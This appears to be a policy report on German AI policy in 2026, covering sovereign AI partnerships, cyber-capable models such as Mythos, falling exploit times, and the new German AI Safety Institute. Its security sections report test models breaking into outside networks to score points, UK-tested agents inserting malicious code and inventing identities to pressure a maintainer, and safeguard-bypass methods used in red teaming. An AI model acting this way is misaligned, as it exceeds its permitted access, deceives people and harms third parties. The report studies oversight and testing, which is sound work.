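In November 2025 the French and German governments announced that they intended to form a partnership with SAP and Mistral AI, a French company that is the best-known European developer of language models. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025) lists four aims, including a sovereign system with built-in AI for enterprise resource planning, the software an organisation uses to manage its money, purchases and staff. The partners also planned AI agents for public bodies and joint innovation labs, and wanted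 to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026, according to 凤凰网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the German coverage.

They missed that date. On 9 October the newspaper *Die Welt* reported that the German government had pulled out. A government spokesperson said there were currently no plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the project independently. Gerke's Hardwareluxx report, *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch*, also described this as a withdrawal. On 14 October heise online (2026) reported that the digital ministry denied withdrawing and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged and the government still backed European AI.

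The AfD then asked about the possible withdrawal and its consequences for federal IT purchasing, as the Bundestag's *KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP thematisiert* (2026) reported in November. The government replied that it had only signed a letter of intent to explore closer cooperation and had never concluded a binding framework agreement, according to the Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026), published on 3 December.

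Germany had no contract to withdraw from, so "withdrawal" is too strong. "Unchanged" is also hard to believe, because the partners had aimed for a binding agreement by mid-2026, and by October the government had neither an agreement nor a plan to buy.

Neither the government nor Mistral gave a reason. 凤凰网 reports two guesses from the European press. One is that Mistral faced more competition after the German AI company Aleph Alpha merged with Cohere of Canada, which gave the public sector another supplier of "sovereign" AI. The other concerns Mistral's quality. *Politico*'s European edition saw a change of course by the search company Ecosia as a sign of how hard it is to build competitive models in Europe.

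The effect on the federal AI platform is probably small. SAP takes part through T-Systems' contract, which is separate from the Mistral partnership. SAP also says its cooperation with Mistral continues. ITZBund could also run Mistral's openly published models, if their licences allow it.

On 26 November the digital ministry confirmed that the federal government would take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro, according to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026), which draws on news agency material. The finance ministry had approved the purchase. The stake is small but carries extensive special rights. Cohere has committed to helping make Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there. The government is also considering a larger stake.

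Cohere develops AI for public administration, defence, finance and other sectors, and designs it to work without the large American data centre operators. That would suit the federal platform. The published commitments cover Cohere's activities in Germany, but do not promise the administration access to its models or continued service in a crisis. Knauth describes the merger as effectively a takeover of Aleph Alpha, so the government is relying on a Canadian-led company to advance German digital sovereignty. This makes more sense as a way to depend less on the United States and China than as a way to have a German supplier.

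### The platform in December 2026

The platform was probably still under construction in early December 2026. Massow's headline put the launch in June, but the article describes only the contract award. In mid-November, Cornelißen also reported a signed contract but no running service. Some offices may already have been testing the platform, since suppliers often prepare one with a few users before announcing it.

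ITZBund can run KIPITZ's models on the administration's existing infrastructure without waiting for the new platform. Moving KIPITZ to the new platform would be an early practical test of the promised open interfaces and portability. States and municipalities will probably join later, because govdigital must place an order for each of them, and each must then connect the platform to its own systems.

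## The security events behind the questions

In April 2026, a month before BMDS signed the platform contract, German banks and authorities were examining Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model that might help attackers break into their systems. Mythos later prompted the AfD's questions.

### Mythos

In Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026), Kolja Gabriel of the German Banking Association describes talks with the finance ministry, other authorities and security experts at member banks. Banks were especially worried because many depend on old technology. Old software often contains mistakes that nobody has noticed, since people need a long time to read millions of lines of code. A model that reads code quickly makes it easier for attackers to find these mistakes, in tax offices' software as well as banks'.

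Mythos can find flaws, such as a missing check on whether a user has logged in, and use them to get into a system. Experts cited by the South Tyrolean news site stol.it consider its speed unprecedented. Anthropic limited trial use of Mythos to a few partners, including the US government and selected companies, and offered the public a restricted version called Fable.

In June even this access stopped temporarily. Anthropic said that US authorities had ordered it to block foreign nationals from using both models. It could not identify its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off. The US government regarded Mythos as a potentially dangerous cyberweapon but had lifted the block by 1 July, according to ntv's *US-Regierung gibt Blockade von Anthropics KI-Modellen auf* (2026). The European Commission criticised the block. For Germany, the block was an example of the dependence that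 BMDS wants to reduce with its AI platform.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated break-in on a small, weakly defended network. In April, Mythos became the first model to beat this test network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026).

The published results on real software look more modest. Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026) that the security company VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 published flaws by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. This number may understate what Anthropic has found, because finders usually give developers time to fix a flaw before publishing it. It also doesn't measure severity, and one flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than hundreds in obscure ones.

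BSI had not tested Mythos, so it had no measurements of its own, and Hesse does not report what BSI learned from its contact with Anthropic. Anthropic could have told BSI how it tested the model or which German software had flaws, but BSI could hardly check such information without running Mythos. It also could not find out how the model performs against typical federal systems, which foreign tests are unlikely to cover.

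Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, had warned about this gap in June. Its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) cites Mythos and argues that the government does not know in enough detail what the most advanced models can do. Bitkom was campaigning for a strong German institute to run such tests, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the lack of any BSI test four months later supports its criticism.

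### The attack on Hugging Face

The reported attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI test model in July made the danger more concrete. ntv's *US-Regierung plant nach KI-Hackerangriffen freiwillige Sicherheitstests* (2026) reported on 4 August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both found that their models had entered other companies' networks without being asked to.

The incidents happened during tests of the models' cybersecurity abilities. In a typical test, the developer gives a model a target, such as a file on a protected computer, and scores the model on whether it reaches the target. The test computers should have no connection to outside systems. If the developer leaves one open, the model may use it to try to reach the target.

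At a press briefing on 25 August, Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on AI safety in Tübingen, linked such behaviour to training, in which developers now have models solve large numbers of tasks and reward them for success. The resulting models are very good at solving problems but sometimes pursue a solution without enough regard for what is allowed. In Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), a machine transcript of the briefing, Geiping describes logs from the British institute. The model's reasoning was first that it was in a simulation and could go ahead, then that the network looked like the real internet, and finally that it should continue because it could earn points. If Geiping is right, sealing test networks better would prevent some incidents but would not remove the underlying tendency.

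At the same briefing, Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, objected to the popular phrase "breaking out" because it suggests that a system knows someone has locked it in. He also pointed out that in many of these situations the developers had greatly reduced the safety measures. The incidents therefore do not reliably show how the public versions of the models behave. The reduced safety measures are less reassuring about the laboratories, where developers switch off safeguards to find out what their newest models can do.

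BSI examined the OpenAI incident, but Hesse's summary of the government's answer does not include BSI's conclusion. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so BSI probably depended largely on what the companies were willing to share.

The incident was relevant to the federal administration even if no German system was involved. KIPITZ uses open models, and Hugging Face is the most common place to download them. An attacker who could change files there might get a manipulated model into a government system. Hesse mentions no such manipulation in July.

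By then, other authorities were concerned. Germany's domestic intelligence service and BSI expected the threat to grow as models became more capable, according to *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026), a report from 3 August. The White House wanted to discuss voluntary measures with several technology companies. The European Commission's AI Office demanded detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

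BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, does not think voluntary commitments are enough. In Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published five days before the government's answers, Plattner predicts turbulent times, and BSI accuses AI companies of being lax about IT security. This criticism is much sharper than anything in Hesse's summary of the government's position.

### Less time to install updates

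In the October answer, BSI mainly warned about ordinary software flaws. A flaw usually becomes public when the developer releases an update that fixes it. The announcement and the changed code give attackers a good idea of where the flaw was. They can then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get into a system.

Meanwhile, each operator has to find out whether it uses the affected software, test the update and install it. A system is exposed from the time attackers have an exploit until the operator has installed the update. AI can greatly speed up the writing of exploits, but it helps less with installing updates when an office has to wait for a maintenance weekend to restart its servers.

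*KI und Cybersecurity* (2026), a blog post by the German email provider mailbox, reports BSI figures on how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after it becomes public. The average fell from 53 days between July 2024 and June 2025 to 25 days over the following twelve months. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 days, the figure in the headline of Frischholz's *BSI-Lagebild*, but that average covers only three months.

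Many organisations install updates about once a month. To estimate how the change affects them, suppose that an office installs updates every 30 days, flaws become public on random days, and attackers always take the average time, T days, to exploit a flaw. If T is less than 30, the chance that attackers are ready before the next update day is (30 − T)/30, and the office is exposed for an average of (30 − T)²/60 days per flaw.

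| Time to exploit | Chance that attackers are ready before the update | Average exposure per exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 53 days | 0% | 0 days |
| 25 days | 17% | 0.4 days |
| 8 days | 73% | 8.1 days |

Between the last two rows, the time to exploit falls by about two thirds, while the exposure rises about nineteenfold. Under these assumptions, weekly updates would remove the exposure entirely, even with a time to exploit of 8 days. In reality, some attackers are much faster than average, so a monthly schedule was never completely safe, and a weekly one isn't either.

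One of the fast cases was PHP2Shell in October 2026, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The flaws let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Technical details leaked before the official update on 21 October, and mailbox reports thousands of attempted attacks in the first hours after the update. An office that installs updates on the first Monday of the month would have left its web server exposed for 12 days, until 2 November. Many operators, including municipalities and hospitals, took their servers offline as a precaution.

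AI models found the flaws, which had been in the code for more than ten years, before anyone wrote an exploit. According to dpa-AFX's *Experte* (2026), an expert at the Cyberagentur, the federal government's agency for cybersecurity research, sees the PHP flaw as an example of a wider development in which attackers can now turn a new flaw into an attack within minutes or hours. The version in the *Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung*, *Experte* (2026), also reports some hope that AI will help to change this, for example by finding flaws before software is released or writing fixes faster.

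In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java component, within hours of its disclosure. PHP2Shell therefore does not prove that AI made the attackers so fast.

The falling average is better evidence, but it covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers have exploited. If BSI groups flaws by the date they became public, the average for the most recent quarter will also be too low, because it leaves out flaws that attackers have yet to exploit. That could explain part of the drop to 8 days, but probably not the earlier drop from 53 to 25.

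Slow updating was a problem long before this. At the end of October 2025, 92% of about 33,000 openly reachable Exchange mail servers were running outdated versions, according to BSI figures that mailbox cites. Microsoft had ended support for two common versions that month, so many of these servers had probably just become outdated. Still, attackers can break into a server that no longer receives fixes without using an advanced model.

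On 3 December 2026, *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen* (2026) reported Plattner's view that German companies, authorities and operators of critical infrastructure still had inadequate basic protection against cyberattacks. The Bundestag's *Schwachstellenmanagement in der Bundesverwaltung* (2026) reported that the AfD had just asked the government, in document 21/9468, about vulnerability management and security checks in the federal administration. The answer could be more useful than general statements about AI, because the government can control how quickly federal offices install updates.

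### How capable the models are

The UK institute's results from April to December 2026 support BSI's assumption that AI models can do much of an attacker's work. The small network that Mythos Preview compromised in April was an easy target. The institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, imitates a company with hardened systems and has no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised it in every completed run, without human help.

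Both models did original security research rather than relying only on known techniques. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, much less than a professional security tester would charge for the same work. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities.

The conditions favoured the models in three respects:

- The models ran with their safeguards off, so the tests measured what they can do rather than what a criminal with an ordinary account could get them to do.
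- No defenders were active, so nobody noticed strange logins or disconnected a compromised machine.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

A well-monitored ministry would therefore be a harder target than Zero Energy. A small authority with nobody watching its network at night would be more like the test, and its systems are probably less hardened. Because of the setup error, it is difficult to say how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

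The institute did not measure how long a model needs to exploit a newly published flaw, so its tests do not directly confirm BSI's 8 days. They also do not show how many attackers have access to such a model. But the government's October answer is already somewhat dated, because the Zero Energy results came out five weeks later.

### What real attacks show

AI has increased the number of software flaws people find. On 13 November, VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 in CVE, the international list of known software flaws. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searches.

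The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures in Cornelißen's article. This suggests that attackers are not keeping up with the number of flaws being published, or don't need to. But because the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,400. Attackers have also had little time to exploit the flaws published this autumn.

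On 19 November, BSI raised its assessment of IT security in Germany from "tense" to "tense to critical" because of developments in AI and in attacks that exploit flaws. Its report *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) reports 48% more exploitation attacks and 57% more scans for vulnerable systems than in the previous period. It also describes AI agents that find flaws, write exploits for them and combine several flaws into new routes of attack.

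These figures count attacks and scans, not the tools attackers used. BSI notes that attackers have been shifting towards exploitation for several years, and the number of new malware variants sent by email fell by 20%. According to mailbox, the total number of attacks rose by only 9%. BSI's score for vulnerable attack surfaces, the systems through which attackers could get in, more than doubled. So some of the increase in exploitation would probably have happened without AI.

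A day before BSI's report came out, the Bundestag's news service published the government's statement that there was no proof attackers had used generative AI against federal bodies. The two are compatible because the statement concerns what investigators could prove about incidents at federal bodies, whereas BSI was assessing the threat to the whole country.

AI leaves few traces on the victim's systems, so better evidence is usually on the attacker's computer or in the records of the company that runs the model. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It had detected the campaign by monitoring its own service. If attackers run an open model on their own hardware, no AI company has such records.

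The significance of this lack of proof depends on how often investigators could prove that attackers had used AI. Suppose they could prove it in 2% of such cases. After 20 AI-aided incidents, there would be a 67% chance (0.98 to the power of 20) that they had no proof of AI use in any of them. After 100 incidents, the chance would be 13%. Under this assumption, the government's statement is almost no evidence against there having been a few dozen AI-aided incidents, but it is evidence against there having been several hundred.

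Nobody knows the true detection rate, and it varies with the type of use. Investigators would probably notice malware that contacts a language model while running, but not an email that an attacker corrected with a chatbot. The statement is therefore better evidence against widespread use of easily recognisable AI malware than against attackers' everyday use of AI. It also provides little support for the view that AI is already behind most attacks on federal bodies. Evidence for that view has to come from what the models can do and how quickly attacks follow disclosure.

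### No separate risk report

Despite these events, the government is relying on monitoring and European rules rather than a separate risk report, as Hesse reports.

The argument for monitoring is reasonable because reports in this field go out of date quickly. BSI's annual report appeared in November 2026, but its reporting period ended on 30 June, before PHP2Shell, the Zero Energy results and the attack on Hugging Face. A report on all the risks of generative AI would need contributions from several ministries and would probably take even longer.

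European rules also cover part of the problem. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The office's demand for information from OpenAI and Anthropic is an example of this oversight. A single national government would have less influence over American companies. But the companies send their answers to Brussels and do not have to share them with the Bundestag.

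Neither argument addresses Bitkom's objection that the government lacks a detailed picture of the most advanced models. Monitoring may give ministries one, but outsiders cannot check it if nobody publishes the results. BSI's annual report is public, but it deals with attacks on IT systems and is not meant to cover other risks, such as unsafe medical advice or AI-generated propaganda. Members of the Bundestag who want an overview have to assemble it from answers to separate questions about language models, AI-written code and cyberattacks.

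## The German AI Safety and Security Institute

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to found an institute to assess advanced AI models, and the government announced the decision that evening. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which consists of ministers and representatives of the security agencies. The current coalition created it to deal with security questions that concern several ministries. Germany had promised to support such institutes more than two years earlier, at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

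### The institute's tasks

The institute is meant to bring together German expertise on the capabilities and risks of advanced models, cooperate with similar institutes abroad and develop common standards with them. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the goal is to assess how such models affect cybersecurity in Germany. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wants the institute to follow Britain's example, test new models such as Mythos quickly and advise the government, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

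Reviewing laws for crises is probably not one of the institute's duties, although the subheading of Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) includes it among them. These laws secure vital goods and infrastructure for the population and the armed forces in an emergency. In osna.fm's *Germany Establishes AI Security Institute to Analyze Advanced Models*, government spokesperson Stefan Kornelius describes the review of the laws and the founding of the institute as separate decisions that the council made at the same meeting.

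The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August, without a ceremony or photo call, as dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) noted. BMDS and the interior ministry set it up jointly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). Its remit had grown by the time it opened. Pralle and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, explain that it is also meant to assess the opportunities of advanced models and pass security findings to businesses and civil society.

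For now the institute is "virtual", meaning it consists of people and equipment at two existing authorities. BSI covers security. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms and energy and now also supervises AI, covers safety. In a second phase, the government wants to expand the institute's capacity and the range of subjects it covers.

### How independent assessment works

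Anyone can test a public model by paying for an account, but the results are of limited use to a government. The developer's safeguards are switched on, so if the model refuses to write an attack program, the tester cannot tell whether it could have written one. The results also come too late, because criminals can already buy access to the same model.

Institutes therefore ask developers for access before release, ideally to a version with reduced safeguards. If they find a problem, the developer can still fix it or delay the model. Open models are an exception because an institute can download them and remove the safeguards itself, but only after release, when many other people can do the same.

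The testers begin with capability tests, in which they give the model tools and a series of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing an exploit for it and taking over a small network. They need to run each task many times. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, there is a 60% chance (0.95 to the power of 10) that it fails ten times in a row, and the testers need about 60 attempts to reduce the chance of seeing only failures to 5%. A failure may also result from poor tools or clumsy instructions. Success is therefore much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failure is that it lacks it.

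For the safeguard tests, the developer switches the protections back on, and the testers try to get around them. They might pretend to be security researchers or split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. This is a form of red teaming, and it mainly measures how much time and skill it takes to get past the safeguards. A government needs to know both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. A model that can't help design a pathogen is much less of a worry than one that can but nearly always refuses, because the danger from the second depends on how long its safeguards hold and whether anyone steals the model.

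All this requires secure computers, partly because developers won't hand over an unreleased model that a rival or a foreign intelligence service could copy from the institute. The computers also have to keep the model contained. Wählisch (2026) reports in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that AI agents the UK AI Security Institute was testing in July 2026 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The UK institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. It found and disclosed the behaviour itself, and set out to change its testing practices. Wählisch, who researches AI governance at the University of Birmingham, concludes that the German institute needs continuous monitoring, strict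 limits on what agents may do, and independent reviews of serious incidents.

Qualified staff will probably be the hardest thing to obtain. Bitkom considers their technical level the decisive factor, because the large developers give the British institute voluntary access to unreleased models partly to benefit from its expertise. A new institute is therefore hard to build from nothing, since developers have little reason to share models with it until it has well-known researchers, who have little reason to join until it has models to test.

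### What Germany has, and what it cannot demand

In early August, a BMDS spokesperson reportedly confirmed that the German institute's core staff at the two authorities were already working and were in contact with partners in France and the United Kingdom and with the European Commission's AI Office. BSI has long experience of testing ordinary IT products, and some of that experience applies to AI models.

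Access to models seems to be missing. In October, BSI had still not tested Mythos, the model Wildberger named as an example in June. OpenAI may be more forthcoming. In *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register from 5 August, OpenAI supports a German institute and offers advice based on its experience abroad, but does not commit to handing over a model.

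According to BSI, the institute will not regulate companies or supervise the market, so it cannot demand a model for testing, order a company to improve its safeguards or delay a release. Like the British institute, it depends on the companies' cooperation. Wählisch points out that such an institute may hesitate to criticise a developer harshly because it could lose access to the next model. Companies can also mention government tests in their own reports without revealing what the testers found.

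The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office powers over the developers of general-purpose models, but Pralle and colleagues still see a reason for a national institute. The Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole, while each member state remains responsible for its own national security. A model that made it easy to attack one widely used piece of German municipal software might be a serious security problem for Germany but have little effect on the EU market.

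In November, Germany's TÜV organisations called for independent tests of the most advanced models instead of trust in their manufacturers, according to the headline of *Frontier-KI*, an article in *manage it*. The TÜV companies sell testing and certification, so they would probably benefit. Still, voluntary testing lets developers choose whether to be tested, and those with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

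### Too close to the regulators?

The institute's two parent authorities have powers of their own. The Federal Network Agency coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in Germany and supervises AI in products that no authority regulated before, while established supervisors, such as BaFin for finance, continue to oversee their own sectors (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). BSI can enforce information security rules.

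Pralle and colleagues worry that this will discourage developers from letting the institute test unreleased models. If a test reveals a serious weakness and the Federal Network Agency learns of it, the agency could ask the European Commission to use its powers against the developer, where this would help the agency with its own supervision. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute give the two authorities only general findings about risks and keep confidential information about particular developers to itself.

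Wählisch worries more that the institute will find a serious danger and nothing will happen. He wants the government to decide in advance which authority can demand corrections, when the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office must get involved, and when the public should find out. He would judge the institute by whether its tests led a company to change a model or helped an authority prevent an incident.

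The two proposals conflict most when a finding is most dangerous. A strict wall would protect the institute's access to models but could keep the finding from authorities able to act on it, while routine reporting could soon lead developers to stop sharing their models. An access agreement could require the institute to report a few defined types of severe finding, such as a practical route to a biological weapon, and keep everything else confidential. Developers would then at least know the terms before they shared a model. Even a limited wall is harder to build in the current phase, because the institute's staff work for the authorities it would have to keep out.

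### Narrow or broad

Bitkom wants the institute to study only the effects of the most advanced models on national security and sovereignty. It lists four dangers: cyberattacks, the development of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI systems, and mass manipulation. It would leave labour law, consumer and data protection, and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. It argues that a small institute with a clear task can resist political pressure more easily and keep a high technical reputation. Kira, a German centre for research on AI risks, had already called in March 2025 for an independent scientific institute for threats to national security that would not be a regulator, according to its register entry *AI Security Institute* (2025).

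Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) prefer a wider remit. According to Wählisch's summary of their position, the institute should also deal with privacy, ethical questions and whether people keep control over AI systems. It would study how employers, the health system, public offices and the police use AI, and how AI affects people and institutions, regardless of the model used.

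Three DFKI researchers, including Kristian Kersting and Kevin Baum, also developed a detailed concept for the institute with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, a cybersecurity research centre in Saarbrücken. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Baum warns against adding to the fragmentation by building another centre. He imagines the institute as an umbrella organisation that connects existing authorities, researchers, industry, standards bodies and AI developers.

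The argument for a narrow start is stronger, mainly because few people can do this kind of testing and Germany has yet to recruit them. A faulty AI system that puts a hospital patient at the back of the queue does real harm, but there are already authorities for medical devices and data protection. Nobody in Germany has the job of checking whether a new model can help to build a weapon. However, an authority with legal responsibility may lack the technical staff to examine a model, which is a weakness in Bitkom's argument. Bitkom's paper partly addresses this by proposing that other parts of government could draw on the institute's expertise for related subjects.

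Bitkom wants the institute to have a narrow remit without regulatory powers. Its members include nearly all the large global technology companies, which have an obvious interest in an institute that cannot fine them. The argument about access may still be correct, and Kira, which isn't an industry association, came to much the same view of the institute's role.

The government has so far chosen a middle course, starting with cybersecurity and broadening the institute's remit later. Pralle and colleagues consider the uncertainty itself harmful, because developers who share a model now cannot know whether the institute will later move closer to regulation. Including "opportunities" also fits poorly with Bitkom's advice to leave AI competitiveness to others.

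Pralle and colleagues would not limit the institute's tests to the general-purpose models that the AI Act classes as a systemic risk, because a much smaller model trained on genomes could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They admit that a definition wide enough to include every such model could overstretch the institute.

### The case for a limited company

Pralle and colleagues see advantages in founding the institute as a GmbH (limited company) wholly owned by the federal government, and Bitkom firmly recommends this. The usual alternative would be a federal authority, with civil service pay and annual budgets. The reasons in both proposals largely concern hiring. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45% since 2023, and the British institute can pay more than the rest of the civil service.

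Their main example is SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, a federally owned GmbH that funds risky inventions. Bodies that depend on federal funding normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. A 2023 law allows SPRIND to make exceptions itself for compelling reasons. It also lets SPRIND carry 30% of its annual federal allocation over into later years. An AI institute could use such a rule to keep money for a model released in January instead of December.

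A GmbH would not get these freedoms automatically. SPRIND has them because the Bundestag passed a special law, and the institute would need one too. Bitkom proposes that the cabinet found the company quickly, followed by a law that grants the pay exemption and, later, access to classified information. The company might then have to hire its first team under ordinary pay limits, when it most needs to attract well-known people. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could get similar freedoms.

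France's institute, by contrast, has no legal personality and connects four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. Germany's virtual phase is similar. Such a network is quick to set up, but each member keeps its own pay scale and superiors.

Becoming a company would not make the institute politically independent either, because the government, as sole owner, would appoint the director and could give instructions. Pralle and colleagues say this would keep the company democratically accountable, which is true, but a minister could also use these powers to steer the research. Wählisch notes that the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and shifted its mission towards innovation and competitiveness. He recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The Bundestag could write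 both into law, whatever the institute's legal form.

Bitkom expects the mission, quick decisions and technical excellence to attract top researchers more than money. It wants the government to start by finding a technical director with an international reputation, who would then choose the founding team. Britain's prime minister at the time personally helped recruit the first experts for the institute there, which assembled a team within eleven weeks.

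### Berlin, for now

Several cities wanted the institute. The strongest campaign came from the Saarland, a small state on the French border that is trying to replace its old industries with technology. Its capital, Saarbrücken, has a university known for computer science, DFKI, CISPA and branch offices of both BSI and the Federal Network Agency. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered to help with the rent. Bavaria promoted Munich and its technology companies, and members of the Bundestag spoke up for Darmstadt and Dresden. Bonn, where BSI has its headquarters, was another possibility.

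The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises. Pralle and colleagues think the second phase should be there for the same reason. If a new model suddenly changes the threat, the staff may have to brief several ministries within hours, sometimes on classified material. The foreign intelligence service moved its headquarters from near Munich to Berlin for similar reasons. The Saarland's economy minister would have preferred a single decision on the merits for the whole institute, and intends to compete again. Germany has long spread federal bodies across the country, so the Saarland has a reasonable chance.

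### The money

Bitkom asked for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. It wants the government to release the money in stages, and only as the institute hires leading experts. Other German proposals start at €60 million a year.

These figures follow the British example. Most of the gap between the two institutes is due to age, since the British one has existed since 2023:

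| | UK institute | German institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about €76 million) | No concrete long-term plan in October 2026 |
| Staff | More than 250 | Initially from BSI and the Federal Network Agency |
| Computing | Priority access to state computers | Existing capacity at the two authorities |
| Organisation | Part of a ministry, run like a start-up | Virtual, permanent legal form undecided |

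The British budget comes to at most about £264,000 per employee, but this also has to pay for everything other than salaries.

It is unclear what the federal budgets for 2026 and 2027 provide for the German institute. The Bundestag passed the 2026 budget in November 2025, more than six months before the decision to found the institute, so BSI and the Federal Network Agency are probably paying for the first phase largely out of their existing budgets. The two authorities may receive some extra posts for 2027, but a large separate budget is unlikely because the government still had no concrete financial plan in October. Bitkom's €75 million would be a big new item by German standards, equal to 60% of the roughly €125 million that Agora's Stephanie Gast Zepeda could clearly identify as AI spending in the 2026 core budget.

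Bitkom's request adds up to €250 million over four years, the same as the rounded ceiling of the four-year AI platform contract. This is a coincidence, because the platform tender is older than Bitkom's paper. The contract covers cloud services, not researchers' salaries or tests of new models. BMDS could perhaps use the contract to order computing power for the institute, but there is no sign that it has. A platform that many offices share would also be a poor place to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

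### The October answer and the position in December

Hesse's summary of the government's answer lists the institute's expansion first among the measures. The parliamentary news service covered another answer on the same day. According to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), the government intended to build up the institute step by step but had no concrete plans yet for its long-term organisation, staff or funding. It has published no staffing or budget figures for the expansion. In July, it had given much the same reply about the institute's legal form.

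The government's work on common standards and test procedures is useful even for a small institute, although Hesse mentions no particular standard or date. If British testers give a model a hundred attempts at a task and German testers give it ten, they can get different results for the same model. With an agreed method, Germany could rely on British results and focus its own testing on what they don't cover, such as software that only German authorities use. Bitkom recommends joining the test programmes that the British and American institutes already run and contributing to international standards through ISO.

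In early December 2026 the institute was probably still in its first phase, with a seat in Berlin and staff from two authorities. Pralle and colleagues point out that until it can test models itself, Germany depends heavily on what partner institutes are willing to share. When the British institute published its results for OpenAI's newest models on 1 December, German officials could read them like everyone else, but they had to ask for anything the British left out.

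## Federal rules on AI-generated code

AI-generated code gets into federal software through suppliers, who include it in programs that authorities order, and through federal employees, who write it with coding assistants. The AfD's questions about security risks and quality assurance apply to both routes, and the government's answer covers contract terms for suppliers and training for employees.

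### Present terms or a decision against disclosure

The government praises AI in programming cautiously. According to the Bundestag notice on the answer, AI "could" help improve the quality of development work, which is an expectation rather than a finding.

According to the body of Hesse's article, the current EVB-IT terms contain no special disclosure duty. The article's opening line says the government does without one ("verzichtet"), which sounds like a decision, but the narrower statement is the better guide. There is no sign that the government has either rejected or promised a future duty.

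The word "special" also matters because a contract's general duties can still require a supplier to mention AI in some situations, even though no clause requires a label.

The government takes a similar approach to its own texts. In its July answer about the digital minister's speeches, published by the Bundestag, it cites guidelines for using AI in the federal administration. Employees are to check AI-generated content before using it, and content normally needs no label once a person has checked its substance, wording and quality. The guidelines cover content in general and do not bind suppliers, but they suggest that the government prefers review to labelling, so a labelling duty for code would depart from its current approach.

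BMDS could start such a change itself, because it runs the federal working group on EVB-IT. *Einkauf von Open-Source-Software mit EVB-IT* (Tegge, 2025) lists the templates the group had adapted for buying open-source software. It accompanies a decision of the IT Planning Council, where the federal government and the states coordinate their IT. The public sector also traditionally negotiates the templates with Bitkom, whose members would have to disclose the information. A general duty to disclose would therefore probably take much longer to introduce than an extra clause in one contract.

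### What a supplier owes under EVB-IT

Administrative rules on the federal budget require federal authorities to use the EVB-IT contract templates for most IT purchases. There are separate templates for buying ready-made software, renting it, maintaining it, using cloud services and having a new program written. For a new program, authorities usually use the creation contract (EVB-IT Erstellung), under which the supplier must deliver a working result.

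The authority describes what the program must do, tests it after delivery and accepts it if it matches the description. A program that loses every tenth application does not match, whether a person or an AI model wrote the faulty code. If the description doesn't mention AI, the supplier can generally choose its own tools.

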